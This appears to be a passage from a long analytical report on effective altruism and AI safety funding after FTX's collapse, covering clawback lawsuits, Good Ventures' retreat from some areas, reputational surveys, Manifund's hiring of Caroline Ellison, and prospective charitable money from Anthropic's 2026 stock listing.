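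Charities also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would fund. When Karnofsky described the tiers, a commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. They said that uncertainty about its standards made people hesitate to found organisations that would need its money. Others worried that readers would treat a ranking of grants as a ranking of organisations. Several grantees, including Habryka, said they would be happy for others to see their tiers.

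In 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and to stop expanding into new ones by default. The areas it was leaving included research on whether digital minds could matter morally and, according to one commenter, work on wild animals and invertebrates. Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees, acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, and said its staff would face tighter limits on what they could recommend.

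Moskovitz explained on the forum that money was not the main constraint. Every area he funded took some of his energy, which he found harder to spare when he lacked conviction about the work. He mentioned arguments with other effective altruists over where to draw the boundaries of his giving, and said some grants also created problems for the wider movement. Some readers suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that he and Tuna did not believe in the work. His explanation partly supports them, since he said he was not yet convinced that insects deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs.

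Good Ventures also stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, which had already lost Open Philanthropy's funding for everything except LessWrong. Lightcone said that all its past funders still considered it cost-effective, but that most could no longer fund it, or expected to give less, for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". Lightcone was asking for donations when it said this, but its account fits what Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy said. Open Philanthropy's staff could think well of a project and still be unable to fund it, because the couple who supplied the money did not want to be held responsible for it. Lightcone had no other funder of similar size to apply to.

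Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped create this situation. He had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract new large donors, and said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for either and had discouraged him from working on them. A commenter objected that Tallinn was already willing to fund such programmes, and that one funded by Open Philanthropy would not be independent of it. Habryka replied that he had wanted Open Philanthropy to cover only development and running costs, which would have made it easier for other donors to give. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka. He also wrote that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the lack of other funders again after FTX collapsed.

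### How the recoveries compare with the other losses

The *FTX examiner report* counted $70 million in recoveries, much less than FTX's grantees could have expected to receive in later years. The Future Fund had planned to grant at least $100 million in 2022 and was well ahead of that pace in its first few months. Three more years at that minimum would have come to $300 million.

An honest FTX could not have afforded these grants, given the shortfall in its customers' accounts. If it had survived another year by continuing the fraud, charities would have received more money and might have faced larger demands for repayment.

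Losses of wealth were also far larger than the recoveries. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* suggests that the wealth committed to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion, so about half of it depended on FTX. Moskovitz's losses are harder to measure. Karnofsky warned that public estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune were too low because they left out money already in foundations, and that Meta shares made up less of the couple's portfolio than people assumed.

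Karnofsky did not say how much of the higher bar was due to FTX and how much to the markets. The timing suggests that FTX mattered more in the short run. Open Philanthropy's capital had been falling for a year, but it paused its grants only when FTX was about to fail. The clawbacks almost certainly did not cause the pause, since the estate had not yet asked any charity to return money.

Open Philanthropy's total giving rose after the crisis, from over $650 million in 2022 to more than $750 million in 2023, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). By 2025, it was giving about as much for AI and other catastrophic risks every two months as the FTX estate had recovered in total from charities without suing. The recoveries were therefore a small loss for the field as a whole, but the charities that had to repay did not necessarily benefit from the later growth, as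 Lightcone's case shows.

### New donors and the Anthropic money

AI safety had more large donors in 2026 than in 2022. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026. It expects $200 million from Longview Philanthropy and up to about $100 million each from the European funders Macroscopic and Astralis. Manifund's full list of funders totals about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's planned $1 billion is 54% of that.

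Much of this was still a plan when Manifund updated the list on 1 November. Coefficient's database listed $287 million in grants for the year so far, but it was missing three grants worth at least another $240 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Longview had taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Astralis had raised just over $60 million by August.

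Nearly all of SFF's growth in 2026 also came from Moskovitz, on whom the field already depended, so it diversified funding less than it appears. SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63 million, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, who had joined as a second funder. Tallinn's contribution was close to SFF's total for 2025. Some grantees have diversified their own funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others among the AI safety group's main supporters. Coefficient has told donors that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can free up roughly another dollar from Good Ventures.

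Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 could change these proportions completely. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion, based on the closing price on 23 November. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, it would exceed Coefficient's entire planned spending for 2026, but very little of the money has been paid out so far.

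About half of the $144 billion is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic has contributed 5% of its shares to the fund but has announced no timetable for giving the money away. The fund may also do little for AI safety charities. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that Anthropic does most of its safety research internally, and suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly.

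Anthropic employees are a more likely source of grants for AI safety. About half of them take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion at a share price of $95. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, some of the money may remain in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

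The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

Anthropic has already made smaller commitments, including $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money pays for political work on AI safety rather than research.

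New money would not necessarily end Coefficient's influence, because the company also advises other donors and expanded that work in October. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna were themselves early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, said in July that the company might grow a lot but he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Coefficient's influence will depend partly on whether Anthropic's staff choose their own grantees or ask Coefficient to choose for them.

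## Damage to reputation and the argument over risky donors

FTX's collapse also damaged effective altruism's reputation, which could have put off donors with no connection to FTX. The damage varied between groups. Many committed effective altruists lost confidence in their leaders, while most of the public had never heard of the movement.

### Opinion surveys

In December 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed effective altruists. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that around half of respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's leaders, norms and central organisations. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, according to *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary published in June 2023. Average satisfaction with the movement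 fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5.

That drop is bigger than it seems. One commenter pointed out that averages on such scales rarely fall below 7, because unhappy members leave and stop answering surveys. Another compared 951 people's scores from before and after the collapse, and found that 43% had become less satisfied and only 4% more satisfied. Respondents gave the "before" scores from memory, in the middle of the crisis, which may have exaggerated the fall. But people who had already left in disgust probably didn't answer, which would have made the fall look smaller.

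*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that satisfaction was slightly lower again a year later, at 6.77 compared with 6.99 at the end of 2022. Published averages for late 2022 differ, so the changes are more informative than the levels. It also found that 41% of respondents thought the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22% disagreed. By then the movement had been through several other scandals, so FTX can explain only part of these results.

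The general public hardly noticed effective altruism's connection to FTX. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* puts awareness of effective altruism at between 1% and 3%, much the same as in May 2022, after checking whether people knew the term. About 99% of Americans who had heard of the movement did not mention FTX. The few who knew about both thought much worse of effective altruism than the rest did, though the estimate is very uncertain. Of 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. A commenter objected that the interviewers had asked where students first heard of the movement, so they would have missed students who first heard of it another way and later thought less of it because of FTX.

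Funding depends more on the opinions of a few hundred donors, AI researchers and government staff than on the national average, and these polls were not designed to measure the opinions of that small group. The best evidence on donors is anecdotal. People raising money for EV's projects said a couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying to grow the movement, a few had given more to make up for FTX, and most had not changed. The best guess in the summary was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for the movement itself had suffered mildly or moderately. If so, AI safety groups lost much more from the end of FTX's grants than from their association with FTX.

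### Subscriptions, donations and website traffic

Figures on people's behaviour look worse. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost an average of 153 a month until September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70%. EA Funds, the group of grant programmes that included the Long-Term Future Fund, had about 20% fewer donors in September 2023 than a year earlier. Its donor numbers usually rose by 36% from November to December, but in 2022 they rose by only 6%.

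Distrust could explain these declines, but so could the drop in money for outreach after FTX failed. The comparison also starts from an unusually good year. In the second half of 2022, publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had brought in many newcomers. 80,000 Hours, however, saw no large effect on its own figures.

Website traffic is an even worse guide to reputation. Visits to the movement's homepage nearly doubled in the month FTX failed, presumably in part because people were reading about the fraud. Sarah (2026), who ran the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that drama drives engagement more than anything else and produces the worst discussions. Engagement fell after what she called the "FTX bump". Her team stopped the decline in 2025. That year the newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers for the first time, after its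 first sustained growth since 2022.

### The Charity Commission and the press

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV's UK charity in December 2022, after the charity reported FTX's bankruptcy as a serious incident. Two of the charity's trustees had connections to the FTX Foundation, and the regulator was worried about conflicts of interest, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024). The inquiry found no evidence of improper conduct. The charity had kept both trustees out of decisions about the bankruptcy, but the Commission criticised a "lack of clarity" over when they were acting for the charity and when for the foundation, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*.

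The inquiry cleared the trustees of failing to protect the charity's money. *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* lists what the inquiry examined: the risk to the charity's assets, the trustees' legal duty to protect them, and how the trustees governed the charity. A board could do well on all three and still have been unwise to let its plans depend so heavily on one crypto founder.

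Lightcone's case shows how a clawback can hurt a charity's reputation. In June 2024, the Guardian reported on the estate's lawsuit and on the guest lists of conferences at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. Some of the speakers had been accused of promoting eugenics or scientific racism. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) repeated the story. Habryka replied that no FTX money had gone into buying the venue. Much of the discussion on the forum was about the Guardian's errors, and one user complained that this had overshadowed the fair point that Lightcone had not answered the estate's messages. The guest lists would probably have drawn criticism anyway, but the lawsuit linked them to stolen money. Nobody has measured whether the coverage cost Lightcone any donations.

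### How Effective Ventures changed

EV commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of EV had known about the fraud.

EV published only this conclusion. It said that further details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, allowing opponents in court to use the material. These are ordinary reasons for an organisation in EV's position, but outsiders have to take a narrow finding on trust. Someone unaware of a crime may still have ignored warnings about a donor's character, and in early 2023 there were allegations that leaders of the movement had received such warnings. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the US board, later said her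 disagreements were mainly about what EV and the movement's leaders had done before and after the collapse. Zachary Robinson, who led the US charity through the crisis, acknowledged in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that some people felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed".

EV also introduced stricter checks on donors and hired more in-house lawyers. One forum user doubted that the checks would stop another donor like Bankman-Fried, because a fraudster the authorities have not caught may look respectable. Background checks mostly find what is already on record, and in early 2022 there was little on record against Bankman-Fried.

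The biggest change was EV's decision to break itself up. In late 2023 it announced that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two. EV had made it easy to start projects, but the crisis showed that when projects share a legal entity, a claim over one project's grant can threaten money that donors gave for another. Separate charities reduce that risk, but each needs its own board, accounts and legal advice.

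### Repaying money already spent

Whether a charity had already spent its grant made little legal difference, but it mattered a great deal to grantees trying to decide what was right. The day after the bankruptcy filing, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that people who had already done the work did not owe the money back. He compared them to an electricity company, which nobody expects to refund what a fraudster paid for power. He suspected that critics went after charity workers because conscientious people are easier to shame. But he took one counterargument seriously. FTX's founders had said they were making money to do good, so returning it might discourage others from stealing for a good cause.

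*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, by an outsider to the movement, replied that Yudkowsky had addressed only money already spent, and that too few people were saying grantees should set aside unspent money for creditors. The author thought that a movement that condemns stealing to give cannot justify keeping the proceeds by saying it will use them well. The same objection applies to grantees who argued that the money did more good with them than it would with crypto investors.

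Habryka agreed that depositors should get their money back but was unsure about using clawbacks to do it. He worried that lawyers, the government of the Bahamas or institutional investors would take much of what charities returned. He also thought that only part of the grant money might have been stolen, in which case it might be fair to return, say, 20%. The author answered that people holding somebody else's money have no right to second-guess the legal process for returning it.

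Creditors have since received more than the 2022 value of their claims, so Habryka's fear that the bankruptcy process would use up the money looks misplaced. But the payouts also make returning grants less urgent. Returned grants now compensate creditors for years of waiting and for missing the rise in crypto prices, whereas in 2022 they would have helped to replace lost savings.

In his comparison, Yudkowsky overlooks that FTX used the electricity it paid for, whereas its customers got nothing from the grants. But a charity that closes to repay its grants will probably return little to creditors, since its main assets may be its staff and their plans. A reasonable compromise is for the charity to return whatever it hasn't spent and as much of the rest as it can afford without failing. Lightcone reached roughly this compromise, but only after an expensive lawsuit.

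### Which donors to accept

Whether charities should have refused FTX's money depends partly on what they could have known. Yudkowsky pointed out that FTX had fooled Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm that presumably saw more of FTX's books than any grantee did. Another investment firm, Electric Capital, stayed away. Blockworks' *Electric Capital Partners* reports that the firm had noticed "yellow flags" in the financing and design of Serum, a crypto token that Bankman-Fried promoted. Electric told its investors this after the collapse, when it had reason to advertise its caution. Doubts about a token are also far from proof that customers' deposits are missing, but a charity can decide against building its budget around a donor without proof of fraud.

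Few charities could have carried out a serious investigation themselves. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), forum writer Nathan Young argues that Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Even a $500,000 investigation would have cost less than 0.4% of what the Future Fund gave away in its first few months. But grantees have little reason to pay for an inquiry that might lose them their donor, and each can hope that somebody else will do it. In the thread about Lightcone's lawsuit, a commenter replying to Habryka suggested that the law could protect large corporate gifts more strongly when the donor company has passed a comprehensive audit, which would give charities a reason to ask for one.

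Effective altruists vouched for Bankman-Fried as well as taking his money. He once sat on CEA's board, and MacAskill became his moral adviser after they met for lunch in 2012, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). The outsider who argued for helping the clawbacks thought the movement's endorsement had given Bankman-Fried opportunities. The issue goes beyond image, because the judge in the Goodly case found it plausible that his reputation as a benefactor had helped to hide the fraud. A charity that accepts a grant without publicity and keeps the donor off its board is still exposed to a clawback, but it does less to help a dishonest donor find new victims.

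Charities can also limit how much they take from any one donor. Suppose a group raises $500,000 elsewhere and allows no donor to supply more than a third of its income. If somebody offers it $1 million, it can accept only $250,000. It gives up the work that the other $750,000 would have funded so that it could survive losing the donor. Few AI safety groups could follow such a rule strictly while Open Philanthropy supplied most of the field's money.

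Reserves involve a similar trade-off. A charity that kept part of each grant until the two-year look-back period had passed could survive a clawback more easily, but it would do less work in the meantime. That is a serious drawback for people who think the next few years will decide how AI turns out. Refusing the money altogether would reduce the charity's work even more, and one charity's refusal would have done little for FTX's customers, since the Future Fund would probably have given the money to someone else.

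### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

In 2026, the argument turned to whether to work with someone who had taken part in the fraud. On 11 September, Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, announced that he had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, who had recently served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. The FTX Recovery Trust was suing Manifund at the time. Chen and Carol (2026) explained in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Ellison had already been working there for two months under the name "Carol".

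Chen said he believed in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped to make creditors whole and served her time. He needed capable staff, and she had built a tool that caught several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund because it had given Manifold its seed funding and inspired much of Manifund's work. Ellison apologised again for what she had done and said she understood why people might not want to work with her.

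Many readers were appalled. Cate Hall, an early commenter, predicted damage to other organisations in the movement. Another commenter thought most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered any other candidates. Robinson, by now CEA's chief executive, wrote that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at CEA events (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). Robinson supported second chances, but said that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule anyone out of a finance job at CEA. He also objected that Chen and Ellison had made a decision that harmed many other people.

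Robinson's last objection applies to risky donors too. Manifund benefited from Ellison's work, while organisations that had no say shared the damage to the movement's reputation. Nobody has the authority to stop a charity from making such a choice, so others can only distance themselves from it. Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. He added that Manifund, which had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million in a year, was too small to represent effective altruism.

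Chen also admitted that the hire might be "lights out for Manifund". The charity had only about $400,000 in net unrestricted assets, enough to last three to six months and far less than the Trust was demanding. Mox, a community space and incubator in San Francisco, was also at risk because it operates under the same legal entity as Manifund. EV had decided to break up partly so that its projects would no longer share a legal entity in this way.

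The hire again raised the question of whether Manifund should repay the $500,000 it had received from the Future Fund. Manifund had used the money for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold chose charities to receive donations. It had passed on most of the money, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, and had offered the rest to the estate. Chen said he was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the lawsuit. He asked a critic whether Manifund should still return the full amount if the estate agreed to accept less, and worried that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it repaid everything. Manifund was still operating in November.

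### Whether regranting is back to the habits of 2022

On 23 November 2026, Young wrote that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". He asked about mistakes in how people gave away FTX's money, apart from the fraud. He had heard that friends performed for regrantors in the hope of getting money, and that at least one regrantor had chosen recipients they found attractive. He wanted better reporting of conflicts of interest and invited investigative journalists to apply for money from Lightcone Commons, a newer source of grants.

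Chen thought the worst errors of 2022 were funders' missed opportunities. He questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private. The fund had hoped this would stop people from changing their behaviour around regrantors, but he suspected it had not really worked. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, so outsiders can spot when regrantors fund their friends, but applicants also know whom to flatter. Chen also suggested an "AI safety court" that would hear complaints and publish its reasoning.

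The evidence that standards have slipped is weak. Young offered an impression and some second-hand stories, and only he and Chen commented in the first few hours. But regranting is attractive because one person can decide quickly without a committee, which also makes favouritism hard to catch. More money will make the problem worse unless funders also pay people to check the grants.

### Wealth from Anthropic

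Much of the new money may come from Anthropic's shares. One argument for accepting it is that it differs from FTX's money. Anthropic sells a product and is now a listed company that has to publish accounts, and its employees are giving away their own shares. A fall in the share price would reduce future grants but would not by itself allow anyone to reclaim past ones. Many employees would also be making separate decisions, so charities would be less exposed to one person's dishonesty or change of heart, though they would all still depend on the same share price.

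Some critics object to where the money would go. Torres considers effective altruism a dangerous cult and thinks billions more for it "should worry us". Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement now mainly supports a small circle of people around the technology industry. It counts nearly $490 million in Coefficient Giving spending on long-term risks in 2025, compared with about $150 million on global health. It also argues that AI safety can hardly be short of money when Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion, and that much safety research makes AI systems more capable.

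The point about Anthropic's value is weak, because investors who buy its shares are not paying for independent safety research. The complaint about a closed circle is stronger. Employees who suddenly have money to give will probably start with people and organisations they know, which is the favouritism Young worried about.

AI safety groups also need to be able to criticise Anthropic. A group funded mostly by the company's shares has a reason to criticise it less, and outsiders may suspect bias even where there is none. The donors' reputations are also at stake, as *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) shows. Charities could reduce both problems by taking money from several sources and refusing to let donors influence what they publish.

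The timing of the gifts is a more immediate risk, because most of the promised money has not arrived and the founders can revoke their pledges. Some FTX grantees had made plans around money that FTX promised but never paid, and a charity that hires staff now in expectation of Anthropic money could end up in the same position.
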